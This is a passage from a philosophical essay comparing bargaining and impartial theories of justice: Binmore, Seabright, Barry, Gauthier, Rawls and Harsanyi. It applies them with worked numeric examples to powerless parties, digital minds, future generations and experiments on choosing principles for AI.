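So far the theory seems to give B more than direct bargaining would, since B gets 38.2 units by equal gains and 33.3 by the Nash solution. But culture sets the indices, and it changes as people unconsciously copy the standards of comparison of those they admire or who seem to be winning. Binmore argues that in a stable setting this process will continue until the fair outcome coincides with the Nash bargain in the game of life. This happens in the medium run, which is longer than a single negotiation but much shorter than the time genetic change takes.

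The ratio of the indices then equals the ratio of the gains in the Nash solution. In the example, the gains are 66.7 and 57.7, so A's index becomes about 1.15 times B's. With those indices, the egalitarian rule gives A 66.7 units instead of 61.8. The utilitarian rule also gives A 66.7, down from 75, so it no longer matters whether anyone enforces the agreement. A and B will both call the result fair, and it is the same division they would have reached by bargaining.

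A stronger fallback has the same kind of effect. If A could keep 40 units without agreement while B still kept none, the Nash solution would give A 80, and in time the fair share would be 80 too. A's gain would then be 40 and B's 44.7, so A's index would be smaller than B's. This fits Binmore's prediction that people will think it fair for someone of high status to take less of a surplus. A still ends up with four-fifths of everything, because the surplus is measured from what A already holds. Under Gauthier's proviso, it would matter whether A took those 40 units from B, but Binmore starts from the present state of affairs, however it came about.

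Binmore himself writes that fairness evolved "as a means of balancing power rather than as a substitute for ...". Ślepowroński reports Mozaffar Qizilbash's objection that Rawls designed the veil to keep status from influencing the principles people choose, and that indices that have adapted to status restore that influence.

Fairness can still make a difference while the indices are adjusting. Suppose the stock suddenly doubles to 200 units, again with no fallbacks, and A's index is still 1.15 times B's. The egalitarian rule gives A about 110 units and B about 90, whereas the Nash solution would give them 133 and 67, so B does better under the old habits than it could by bargaining. Dividing resources in space would involve a far larger increase. If the parties did it quickly and could not reopen the division, the weaker ones might keep some of that advantage, but only if the strong followed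 their habits when the stakes were unusually high. Binmore warns that people's sense of fairness evolved for small matters such as who goes through a door first.

### Objections about history and motive

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, accepts much of this framework but thinks it leaves a long stretch of history unexplained. For thousands of years between the first farmers and the industrial age, societies flourished while overwhelmingly accepting very unequal ideas of justice, which is puzzling if people inherit an egalitarian norm. Seabright's partial explanation is that many of these societies relied on slaves, who couldn't walk away from the social contract as a discontented forager could.

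The medium-run result supports the same conclusion, because where a few people control land and force, the standard of fairness should come to suit them. But since the theory fits both foragers and slave owners, we can infer little from it about how equal a fair division will be. "Egalitarian" here means only that people's gains follow a fixed proportion, which can be any proportion at all. Binmore doubts that the social contracts that arose after the invention of agriculture share any universal principles.

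Seabright also presents a dilemma. If foragers watched one another closely enough to punish every cheat, they could have bargained directly, and a person with a moral sense would have lost out to one without it. In the curved example, A gives up almost 5 units by accepting equal gains instead of the Nash division. If they watched less closely, a forager who found honey while alone could eat some and hide the rest, and agreements among purely self-interested people would often have failed. Binmore answers the first half of the dilemma by saying that fairness evolved for occasions when people can't bargain face to face. That is plausible for two people meeting in a doorway, but less so for the division of a large kill, where everyone is present and has time to argue.

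Seabright thinks people evolved a real disposition to return kindness and punish cheating, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, agrees, and adds that the equilibria of the folk theorem are not dynamically stable in games with several players. Both read Binmore as assuming that people care only about themselves and their kin. His formal theory assumes less, since a player's payoffs can represent any consistent aims, but he does think that people's concern for strangers is too weak to support a society.

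Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that most people will often make small sacrifices for others and a few will sometimes make big ones, but that the evidence does not support his critics' larger claims. This doesn't answer Seabright's point that small sacrifices are enough. If a few people reliably return favours, selfish people have a reason to behave well to be taken for one of them.

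The dispute about motives also affects which rule is stable. Upbringing might make people feel guilty enough about cheating that a utilitarian agreement would need no outside power to enforce it. In the example, B expects to gain 12.5 units by demanding a re-run, but would accept 25 units if guilt outweighed that gain. Binmore's case for egalitarian norms therefore depends on his view that conscience is weak, as well as on the mathematics.

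Sugden doubts that the veil plays any part in ordinary fairness. Drivers at a crossroads need no imaginary bargain to give way to whoever arrived first. They do so because they expect others to do the same, and they resent anyone who breaks the rule. Binmore replies that an equilibrium has both a rational and an evolutionary interpretation, since a process that always moves towards better replies can stop only where rational players would. This explains how evolution could reach a bargaining solution without anyone calculating it, but doesn't show that it reached the one he proposes. Binmore accepts that his method is speculative.

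### Can the theory support reform?

Binmore wants people to use the veil for large questions of social reform as well as small ones. Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's own theory counts against this. Binmore repeatedly warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies, but his proposal does that. He also never compares fairness with the other means by which large societies coordinate, such as prices and hierarchies. Ślepowroński would leave fairness to local communities and use other mechanisms on a larger scale.

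Ślepowroński also raises a worry, taken from the philosopher Cyril Hédoin, that people may see no reason to follow their sense of fairness once they accept the theory that it reflects past relations of power. This would be serious for a weaker party, because the fair share may be all it can appeal to. But if B and everyone else will still punish A for taking more than its customary share, A has the same reason as before to keep to that share, even if it knows where the convention came from.

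Binmore denies that he needs any moral authority for his hopes of a fairer society. He regards them, like everyone else's, as accidents of upbringing. People who share such hopes can change the social contract if enough of them are close to power, and they should find out which changes are feasible before asking which is best. He thinks a campaign against slavery would have been pointless in the ancient world, where even Aristotle believed that some peoples were slaves by nature. A defender of impartial justice can agree that the campaign would have failed and still say that the slaves were wronged, whereas Binmore can say only that he would have wanted slavery to end.

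### What is left for those who cannot act

Slaves could work badly or run away, whereas C, the party with interests but no leverage, has no moves in the game of life. Its minimax payoff is whatever the others choose to leave it, so the folk theorem guarantees it nothing. C also cannot demand a re-run behind the veil or punish anyone who ignores the demand. A and B could form empathetic preferences about being C, and a habit of counting everyone might give C a share for a while. But if the indices settle in proportion to what each party would gain by direct bargaining, C's index falls towards zero.

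Relatives are a partial exception, because Binmore thinks people have an inborn concern for them. Even this concern has limits. Binmore notes that infanticide is common in foraging societies.

The folk theorem does allow one other kind of protection. According to Seabright, Binmore thinks that children look after elderly parents because the community would censure them if they did not. This works even if the parents have no power. Similarly, A, B and C could receive 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7 units year after year, provided that B stops cooperating with A whenever A withholds its part of C's share, and A does the same to B. This is an equilibrium because A and B each get more than their minimax payoffs of 40 and 10, and either would lose by cheating alone. But if they abandoned the custom together, each would gain about 8.3 units, and unless A or B cares what happens to C, the theory gives them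 no reason to keep it.

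## Barry's case for impartial standards

Brian Barry, who argued for impartial standards in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), thought that results like this one show why a bargain cannot be the test of a just division. Besides C's exclusion, he saw a problem in the bargain between A and B. If the disagreement point was unjust, the final shares carry that injustice, even though both parties gain and B consents.

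### Braithwaite's musicians

Barry began *Theories of Justice* with a dispute between two musicians, under the heading "Don't Shoot the Trumpeter!" He took it from a Cambridge lecture in which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955) tried to show that game theory can help with practical moral problems. Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet, and his neighbour Luke plays classical piano. According to The Spectator's review of the lecture, *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), each man can hear anything louder than conversation from the other's flat, and both have the same single hour of leisure each day.

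Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, traces the difference to the two men's tastes. Matthew would rather both men play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if talks fail and both men play every evening, which gives him a threat advantage. If their tastes were reversed, Luke would have the advantage.

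Braithwaite used the geometry of a parabola, but the Nash solution shows the same effect more simply. Suppose an evening is worth 10 to a man who plays alone and 4 to the neighbour who keeps quiet for him (the numbers are invented). The table shows how they would divide 12 evenings, depending on what happens if they fail to agree.

| Without an agreement | Worth to Matthew | Worth to Luke | Matthew's evenings | Luke's evenings |
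|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither plays, and Luke enjoys the quiet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both play, and Matthew doesn't notice Luke | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The last row matches a variation Rawls proposed, in which Matthew plays the drums and Luke plays violin sonatas. If Matthew does not care whether Luke plays, Braithwaite's method lets Matthew play as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that "clearly something has gone wrong", and that the method lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

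Choosing a more peaceful baseline does not solve the problem. In the third row nobody makes any noise, yet Luke gets twice as many evenings as Matthew because he likes silence more. Barry then examined other baselines and whether a standard could work without one.

Unequal shares can be fair. If Matthew had a concert to prepare for, Luke might agree that Matthew should have more evenings for a while. But if Matthew says only that he minds the noise less than Luke does, Luke has a reason to give in but no reason to agree that the division is fair.

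### Why consent does not repair the starting point

Even if A took 15 of its 40 units from B, B still gains by agreeing to the 65–35 split. According to *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, a newspaper column in Il Sole 24 Ore, Barry's complaint is that people may accept terms only because they have no better alternative. Sládeček (2016), in *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere*, notes that it can be rational to cooperate with someone who exploits you, even on terms close to slavery, if refusing would leave you worse off.

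A bargaining rule takes the disagreement point as given, even if it resulted from force or fraud, so the rule cannot correct that injustice. To know whether the agreed terms are just, we therefore have to judge the disagreement point by a standard that does not come from a bargain.

Gauthier accepted much of this, so his proviso takes the 15 units from A before bargaining begins. Rawls went further in a later book, quoted in Otsuka (2025), *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, where he denied that wealth, political power or "native endowments" may set the terms of political justice, any more than threats may. Gauthier would let A keep whatever its greater talent produces. Both therefore think bargaining needs a fair starting point, but they disagree about which advantages make one unfair.

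A follower of Hobbes can reject the argument at the outset. Hobbes held that nothing is unjust until people have made agreements and someone can enforce them. On that view, A did B no injustice by taking the 15 units, so the seizure cannot make the bargain unjust. Barry's criticism is effective against anyone who thinks the seizure wronged B, but it does not prove this to someone who denies it.

### Impartial rules and partial lives

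Critics often complain that impartiality would forbid people to favour their own families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) cites a notorious example from William Godwin in 1793. Godwin thought that a person who could save either a great archbishop or a chambermaid from a fire, but not both, should save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid was his own wife or mother. He asked what "magic" there was in the word "my".

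Barry answered by distinguishing two levels of impartiality. First-order impartiality requires a person to ignore his private ties when he decides what to do. Second-order impartiality requires rules that people could freely agree to if they were all seeking reasonable terms. Barry's theory of justice requires only the second. Elster (2009), in *Mimicking impartiality*, quotes Barry's discussion of a rescue like Godwin's. A man can't claim that everyone ought to rescue his own wife in particular, but he can claim that all men should rescue their own wives, because this rule gives nobody's wife a special place.

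Impartial rules sometimes call for impartial conduct. In Sládeček's examples, a parent may look after her own children before other people's, but she must not favour one of her children over another. She must also judge fairly if she judges a competition in which her child takes part. Barry thought that people would reject any rules that left them too little discretion over matters such as whom to befriend.

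The same distinction limits which political questions are matters of justice. In *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, a review of a book of essays on Barry, Cross (2001) explains that Barry counted the distribution of income and wealth as a matter of justice but left much else to ordinary political argument. In his view, justice requires a modern society to provide health care, for instance, but does not specify how. Applied to the long-term future, this would make the size of each party's share of resources a matter of justice and leave each party largely free to decide how to use it.

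Barry's example of a political decision is a referendum on a dam that would wipe out a rare fish, the snail darter. A voter who wanted to save the fish and lost can think the result bad but still accept it as just, because she thinks the procedure treated both sides fairly. Barry argued that a utilitarian voter is in a more awkward position, because she would have to believe both that the dam makes the world worse and that building it produces the most good. Paul Kelly replied that she can keep the two judgments separate, one about how to run a society and the other about fish. Cross sides with Barry, arguing that maximising utility is itself a view about what is good.

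Some feminist philosophers object that even this version gives impartiality too much authority. Diemut Bubeck, in one of the essays Cross reviews, asked why impartial rules should always override care for particular people, since someone can face a real conflict between the two. Barry had warned that a morality of care alone would lead people to look after only their families. Bubeck answered that care can extend to anyone, and that she wanted neither justice nor care to take automatic priority. Barry conceded that he is wrong if care theorists are right about this.

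### The wish to justify oneself to others

Barry held that a theory of justice must explain what makes rules just, why people would follow them, and how the two answers fit together. He argued that mutual advantage fails on the last point, because someone who accepts rules only because they benefit him will break them when he can gain by doing so unnoticed. Barry also considered a version in which people accept the terms of a mutually advantageous bargain and then keep to them out of fairness, but he rejected it because a person who cares about fairness has no reason to uphold a bargain whose terms are unfair.

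His own answer is that people want to be able to defend their conduct to others. He borrowed this motive from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, along with Scanlon's test that just rules are those nobody could reasonably reject. According to Cross, the people who choose the rules in Barry's theory want to advance their own aims but also "to find principles that others similarly motivated could also accept". Barry thought that most people have this wish, whatever else they believe about how to live. The motive fits the standard well because, if A wants terms that it can defend to B, learning that its share came from a threat gives A a reason to accept less.

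### What Barry thought Rawls had mixed together

In *Theories of Justice* Barry traced some of the trouble in Rawls's theory to his mixing of the two traditions. Rawls adopted Hume's circumstances of justice, including a rough equality of power, and assumed that the parties to his contract are indifferent to one another's interests. Both assumptions belong to the theory of mutual advantage. But he also put the parties behind a veil of ignorance so that nobody could use bargaining power, which belongs to the theory of impartiality.

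Rawls had an answer to part of the charge. He assumed mutual disinterest so that his principles would not depend on strong natural affections, and he allowed that people may find they care about one another once they know who they are. The parties' lack of concern is therefore part of the thought experiment, and we can infer little from it about the motives of real citizens. The charge is harder to answer when it concerns who takes part. If justice holds only among those of roughly equal power, C is excluded for being weak before the veil can hide that weakness.

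Barry dropped both the Humean conditions and the veil of ignorance. Cross explains that Barry wanted people to know their own circumstances, because otherwise they cannot really agree or disagree. If a system benefits 95% of people at the expense of the other 5%, requiring everyone to agree lets the 5% object, knowing that they are the ones who would lose out.

### Gauthier's reply

In his contribution to the essays, Gauthier defended mutual advantage against the charge of instability by arguing that people do best in the long run if others see them as trustworthy, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross thinks it is an open question whether enough people would reason this way to keep an agreement stable. But Barry's objection to baselines would still apply even if everyone did and Matthew kept scrupulously to his 26 evenings.

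Gauthier's theory also poses a challenge to Barry, because a person may have no reason to follow just terms that do not serve his aims. Under an equal division among A, B and C, A would get 33.3 units instead of 65. If A does not care about what it can justify to others, nothing in Barry's theory makes that loss worthwhile. Barry thought it absurd to demand that a theory "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them behave justly regardless of what they want.

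That reply is fair as a point about the meaning of justice. A may not regret acting unjustly, but that does not make its share just. Nor can Gauthier claim that his own theory motivates everyone to be just, since A could still gain 10 units by cheating B if it were a good enough liar. But Barry cannot raise motivation as an objection to his opponents' theories and then dismiss it when they raise it against his. Wolff (1996) asked whether anyone could win the contest between theories of justice on the grounds Barry chose, and Cross reports that Wolff doubted a theory of justice needs to cover motives at all. If Wolff is right, Barry loses his argument from inconsistency and Gauthier loses his reply, so the objection about starting points becomes the main issue. Whether instability counts against a standard of justice is a separate question.

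### Weale's attempt to combine the two views

The political theorist Albert Weale tried to keep both mutual advantage and impartiality in a 2013 book on democracy and the social contract. The parties to his contract seek mutual advantage, but they have roughly equal bargaining power and reason together about the terms. This removes much of what Barry objected to. If A and B each start with 25 units, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, which an impartial judge might also choose.

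*Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* (2017) argues that the two views are incompatible and that Barry's is better. It holds that democratic deliberation needs material equality as well as equal power, which is plausible, since a party with 40 units to live on can hold out longer than a party with 10. It also questions Weale's claim that workers should keep the full fruits of their labour. That rule would leave nothing for someone in C's position, who produces nothing.

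The two views still conflict over what should happen when power is unequal. If justice requires people to make power equal before they bargain, then we have already used an impartial standard to decide who deserves an equal position. If equal power is just a fact about some societies, the terms may change as soon as one side grows stronger. Weale's proposal may be a good way to design institutions for people of similar strength, but we would still have to choose between the two standards. Wolff also asked whether we should want a single theory. One could use bargaining among equals and rely on impartiality to protect everyone else, but one would still be using an impartial standard to decide where bargaining is allowed.

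### What Barry must assume about equality

Barry intended *Justice as Impartiality* to offer "a universally valid case in favour of liberal egalitarian principles". *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (2009) quotes this phrase and argues that he failed. Cross sets out the three premises Barry starts from: human beings are fundamentally equal in moral status; inequalities in rights and resources need a justification that can be given to those who get least; and nobody can justify a policy to those who do badly under it merely by pointing out that others do very well.

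Barry's conclusions depend almost entirely on these premises. Weale, in an earlier essay on Barry, called the imagined agreement an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle" that adds nothing to them. Cross replies that Barry meant it only to organise the argument and thought that people could reach the same conclusions without it. This makes the truth of the premises even more important. Matt Matravers argued that impartiality can defeat mutual advantage only with a substantial commitment to equality, and that Barry was showing people what follows if they accept that commitment. Barry agreed that this was his position. His case is therefore universal only if everyone has reason to accept the equality of persons, which he assumed without proof.

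A mutual-advantage theorist does not have to accept moral equality. Nash treats the parties equally because he assumes they are equally skilled bargainers, and Gauthier because he assumes they are equally rational. Neither assumption implies that their interests matter equally. Binmore's theory does not rely on moral equality at all. Rawls conceded that egoism is logically consistent, though he thought it incompatible with the moral point of view.

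A theorist who wants to condemn some starting points will find the refusal harder to sustain. If Gauthier's proviso is a moral premise, as it seems to be, then A owes B something whatever A's own interests are. Barry's premise is much stronger, because a person could owe others non-interference without owing them an equal say or an equal share. He needs the stronger premise to cover C, because A and B can leave C with nothing without taking anything from C. He stated it for human beings, so a defender who wanted to protect powerless parties that aren't human would have to extend it.

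## Choosing the division from behind a veil of ignorance

Barry protects C, the powerless party, by assuming from the start that everyone's interests count equally. The veil of ignorance can protect C even when the people choosing are self-interested, because someone who doesn't know whether he will be A, B or C has a reason to look after C. Binmore treats the veil as a habit that people evolved, whereas John Rawls and John Harsanyi used it as a test of what is just. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind it would choose.

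### Rawls's original position

Rawls's original position is an imagined meeting to choose the basic principles of a society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences. They do not know their own talents, class, religion or aims, or how developed their society is. The entry contrasts them with the parties to John Locke's social contract, who know all these things. Most of Locke's parties would probably give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of government, and the result could be a constitution under which only propertied white men vote. Rawls wanted to rule out such agreements.

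Rawls argued that the parties behind the veil would give everyone the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Beyond that, they would adopt the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if these make the least advantaged better off than any other arrangement would.

The difference principle favours unequal shares when they leave the worst-off party with more than equal shares would. Suppose that letting A keep more leads it to produce more, so that the stock grows from 100 units to 120 and the shares become 45, 40 and 35. C, the worst off, then has 35 units instead of the 33.3 it would get from an equal division of 100. But if the stock is fixed at 100, any inequality leaves someone with less than a third, so equal shares are best.

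Rawls measured people's shares by primary goods, which he thought every citizen needs whatever their aims, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Someone who could use every star therefore has no larger claim than someone who wants a quiet life, although the Nash solution would give the first person more.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, pointed out that he had used the same thought experiment before Rawls did. In his version each chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. With n people whose utilities are u_1 to u_n, each place has a probability of 1/n, so

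expected utility = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n

Harsanyi's chooser picks the principles that give the group the highest average utility. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2022) give an example with five places in society. One set of principles gives the places utilities of 10, 45, 40, 70 and 50, and another gives them 60, 25, 30, 20 and 65. Harsanyi's chooser picks the first set because its average is 43 and the second's is 40. A chooser who looked only at the worst place would pick the second set, where the lowest utility is 20 rather than 10.

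Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not need the veil. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that it assumes expected utility theory governs both what is good for each person and what is good morally, and that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. Moral value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good morally, so moral value can depend only on each person's expected utility. The value of a fifty-fifty gamble lies halfway between the values of its two outcomes, both for each person and morally, and at other odds it shifts in proportion. Only a weighted sum meets this condition for every gamble. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* stresses that this form is the surprising part, since one might have expected, for example, a sum of logarithms.

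The theorem does not determine the weights, however. A ranking that gave A and B full weight and C almost none would satisfy every premise. The equal-chance veil rules out such a ranking, because a chooser who is as likely to be C as to be A must count both equally.

### Both rules applied to A, B and C

The table compares three divisions of the 100 units: the bargain between A and B, the bargain that also needs C's consent, and equal shares. It gives the average value when everyone values units linearly and when value grows with the square root of the units.

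| Shares of A, B and C | Average value, linear | Average value, square root | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 35, 0 | 33.3 | 4.66 | 0 |
| 56.7, 26.7, 16.7 | 33.3 | 5.59 | 16.7 |
| 33.3 each | 33.3 | 5.77 | 33.3 |

Under Rawls's rule, the chooser picks equal shares in both cases. Harsanyi's chooser picks them only if extra units are worth less to people who already have many. With linear values, he is indifferent among all three divisions and would be equally content to give A everything. If A also got twice as much value from each unit as B and C did, the chooser would prefer to give A everything, because average value would then be 66.7, compared with 44.4 under equal shares.

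So Harsanyi's veil protects C only because most people value their first unit of a resource more than their hundredth. That assumption is safe for food and housing, but less safe for galaxies if the choosers include people who want as many happy lives as possible.

### Whether the worst-off should always come first

Rawls's parties compare options by their worst outcomes, a rule known as maximin. Harsanyi thought this irrational. If you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a plane crash is. He thought the difference principle was an equally bad moral rule. If a doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one dying of cancer, the principle requires giving the dose to the cancer patient, who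 would gain only a few months.

Rawls's Kantian defence was that favouring the patient who benefits more would treat the other merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a drug to which he has no prior claim doesn't use him for anything. He added that if it did, giving absolute priority to the smaller need would treat the healthy patient as a means too.

A defender of Rawls can also say that the difference principle is meant for constitutions and economic systems, and that a doctor treating patients needs other rules. This answers the antibiotic example but not the general worry. Suppose one economic system would give A, B and C 34 units each and another would give them 90, 90 and 33. Maximin favours the equal system, even though A and B together would get 112 fewer units under it and C would get only one more.

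Rawls defended maximin only when the chooser cannot reliably estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an intolerable outcome under the other options. The Pomona notes quote him as saying that the original position gives "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. In the choice between a split of 34 each and a split of 90, 90 and 33, the worst outcomes are almost the same, so the last condition fails and the argument for maximin is weak. The argument is much stronger against the split of 65, 35 and 0, where C may not survive.

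Self-interested people behind the same veil can reach different answers. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than technical questions in decision theory. Rawls withheld the odds of ending up in each position to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi made those odds equal to model an impersonal point of view. If Moehler is right, we cannot use the veil to determine which ideal is correct, because each man chose his ideal when he decided what the people behind the veil would know.

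### Who gets a place behind the veil

A veil of ignorance protects only those the choosers might turn out to be. Suppose the division must provide for A, B and 98 digital minds with no leverage. A bargain between A and B still gives A 65 units, B 35 and the digital minds nothing. If the choosers could turn out to be only A or B, they may prefer to give each of them 50 units, which also leaves the digital minds with nothing.

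If all 100 have places, each chooser has a 98% chance of being a digital mind. With square-root values, the bargain is then worth 0.14 on average, while an equal division of one unit each is worth 1. That makes equal division about seven times as good as the bargain, compared with about 24% better when there were three places. With linear values, though, Harsanyi's chooser remains indifferent despite the 98% chance of being powerless, because a 1% chance of 65 units plus a 1% chance of 35 is worth exactly one unit, the same as an equal share.

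Counting places also becomes harder if minds can be copied. Suppose the 98 digital minds are exact copies of one original. If each copy counts, equal division gives the copies 98 units and leaves A and B with one each. If the copies count as one party, they share 33.3 units and get about 0.34 apiece. Counting every copy lets anyone with enough computers enlarge the share of minds like their own, but counting the copies as one party gives a mind's interests less weight merely because others resemble it. The choosers might want a rule about who may make copies, but they can't work out their odds of occupying each place until someone has decided how to count the copies.

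A similar difficulty arises when people's existence depends on the choice. Suppose the 100 units could support either three people or 100 people, sharing equally. The value of a life is the square root of that person's share, and never existing has a value of zero.

| Policy | Average for those who exist | Average over 100 possible people |
|---|---|---|
| Three people share the units | 5.77 | 0.17 |
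| One hundred people share the units | 1 | 1 |

Choosers who know they will exist prefer a population of three, while those who might never exist prefer 100. Rawls avoided the choice by stipulating that the parties are all alive at the same time. Arrhenius and Andersson report in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that he gave no clear reason for this beyond saying that a meeting of all actual or possible people would "stretch fantasy too far".

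Rawls reserved the original position for beings with the capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. He included children because they have this capacity even before it develops, but the requirement excludes most or all animals. Harsanyi's version could admit any creature with preferences, provided that a chooser can compare a hen's life with a farmer's. As with the bargaining formulas, the result depends on who counts as a party, and someone must decide that before anyone can choose impartially.

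### Saving for later generations

Rawls could not simply apply the difference principle across time. Suppose the first generation has 10 units per person, and saving 2 of them would give every later generation 20 instead of 10. Maximin over all generations forbids the saving, because it would leave the worst-off generation with 8 units instead of 10. A society could then never grow richer, even if a small sacrifice would benefit every later generation.

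Rawls proposed a separate just savings principle. Each generation must leave enough to establish and preserve just institutions, but once those institutions are secure, the generation need not make its successors any richer. Rawls had difficulty explaining why the parties would agree to save at all. They know they are contemporaries and cannot change what earlier generations left them, so they would do best to save nothing.

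In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls solved this by assuming that each party cares about someone in the next generation, so concern passes from one generation to the next. In Arrhenius and Andersson's example, a grandfather takes account of his granddaughter because he cares about his son, who cares about her. Jane English objected in 1976 that Rawls had elsewhere rejected benevolent parties as an unnecessary and overly strong assumption. Barry complained that Rawls made the assumption only to get the right answer.

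Arrhenius and Andersson add their own objection. Planting a bomb that kills children in a park is wrong for the same reasons whether it goes off today or several generations from now. But on Rawls's account, the later children matter only because their suffering would distress people in a chain of affection that leads back to the present, whereas present people count as free and equal persons.

Rawls later dropped the chain of affection. In his revised account, the parties choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they do not know which generation they belong to, they can't favour their own. This is a clear improvement, though Stephen Gardiner points out that the account is a poor fit for a first generation, which has no predecessors, and for cases where earlier choices determine how many generations there will be.

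This revision still leaves what Arrhenius and Andersson call the new assignment problem, which is deciding whose beliefs should go into designing the agreement. The classical assignment problem is deciding who should receive benefits and who is responsible for providing them. In his later work, Rawls justified the original position by ideas already implicit in the culture of a democratic society. He drew his list of primary goods from those ideas, so it reflects what present citizens think a free and equal person needs. A list from two hundred years ago would have been different, and later generations may reject ours.

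A defender might answer that some ideals last, such as the idea of free and equal persons. Arrhenius and Andersson reply that people could keep this ideal and interpret it very differently, and that democracies can collapse. They imagine Ada, born while her society is democratic, and Bea, born after it has become authoritarian. If using up natural resources would wrong Ada, it would wrong Bea too, whatever the people around her believe.

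Rawls could avoid the problem by claiming that people in every society need the same primary goods, but he would then have to defend a universal claim that his later theory was meant to do without. The claim is doubtful if some future citizens are digital minds, who may have little use for some of the things we want. Harsanyi's chooser judges each life by the preferences of whoever lives it, so Harsanyi doesn't need a list of primary goods. But present people may help decide what later minds prefer, and a mind built to want very little would count as well off by his standard even if it had almost nothing.

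### Choosing rules for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gave an early account of how the veil might apply to AI. He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, and that building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles, and considered the veil as one option. He thought people behind it would want AI to be safe, and would probably want to keep opportunities for human control. More tentatively, he suggested that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people most.

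Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people online, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some much richer than others, and earned a bonus for every tree. Computer programs controlled the other three harvesters, though in four of the five studies participants believed these were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help those in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richest. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

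People behind the veil of ignorance were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the two largest studies, of about 890 people each, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6 and 2.2. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would turn an even chance into about 72%. In the first study, the veil multiplied the odds by 9.3, but that study had only 239 people and a margin of error from 2.7 to 37.6. In a fifth study, which replaced the verbal descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the researchers found no clear effect.

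These choices count against Harsanyi's view as a prediction of how people choose. A participant with an equal chance of each field could expect a larger bonus from the rule that collected the most trees, and with at most £1.50 at stake, few people had reason to fear getting a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness influenced the choices more than attitudes to risk did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have called a choice fair because they had already made it. People behind the veil also favoured the worst-off when they knew the others were bots, to whom they presumably owed nothing.

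The researchers offered only two rules, and people given more options tend to choose something in between. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had earlier asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income, without knowing which income they would receive. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. One group chose Rawls's principle, and one chose the highest average without a minimum.

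Deck and colleagues then ran the experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. The guaranteed minimum won in 29 of 33 groups, and Rawls's principle in none. The results depended heavily on the models and the language used. With models from Chinese developers, 14 of 33 groups chose Rawls's principle, compared with 4 of 33 for American models. Half of the groups working in Spanish chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 30 of 34 in English. Agreement among such agents is therefore poor evidence of what people would choose.

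The human results also need careful interpretation. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the DeepMind team said they would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and with other uses of AI. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) found in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of the field, that people choose differently behind a veil than when they act as a planner dividing resources among others, and that they care a great deal about where income differences come from. An experiment that assigns fields at random cannot show whether participants would let A keep 40 units that it had produced itself. The experiments suggest that people who might turn out to be C would guarantee C something, but they do not show how much or who counts as a C.

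### Whether the choice binds anyone

Suppose everyone behind the veil would choose equal thirds. Once A knows that it is A, keeping to that choice leaves it with 31.7 fewer units than bargaining would. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Rawls's behalf that the original position is meant to help people work out what follows from convictions they already hold, not to create obligations. One such conviction is that nobody deserves a larger share for having been born strong. A person who holds those convictions is committed to the result even without having agreed to it. But if A does not hold them, the thought experiment gives it no reason to give up anything.

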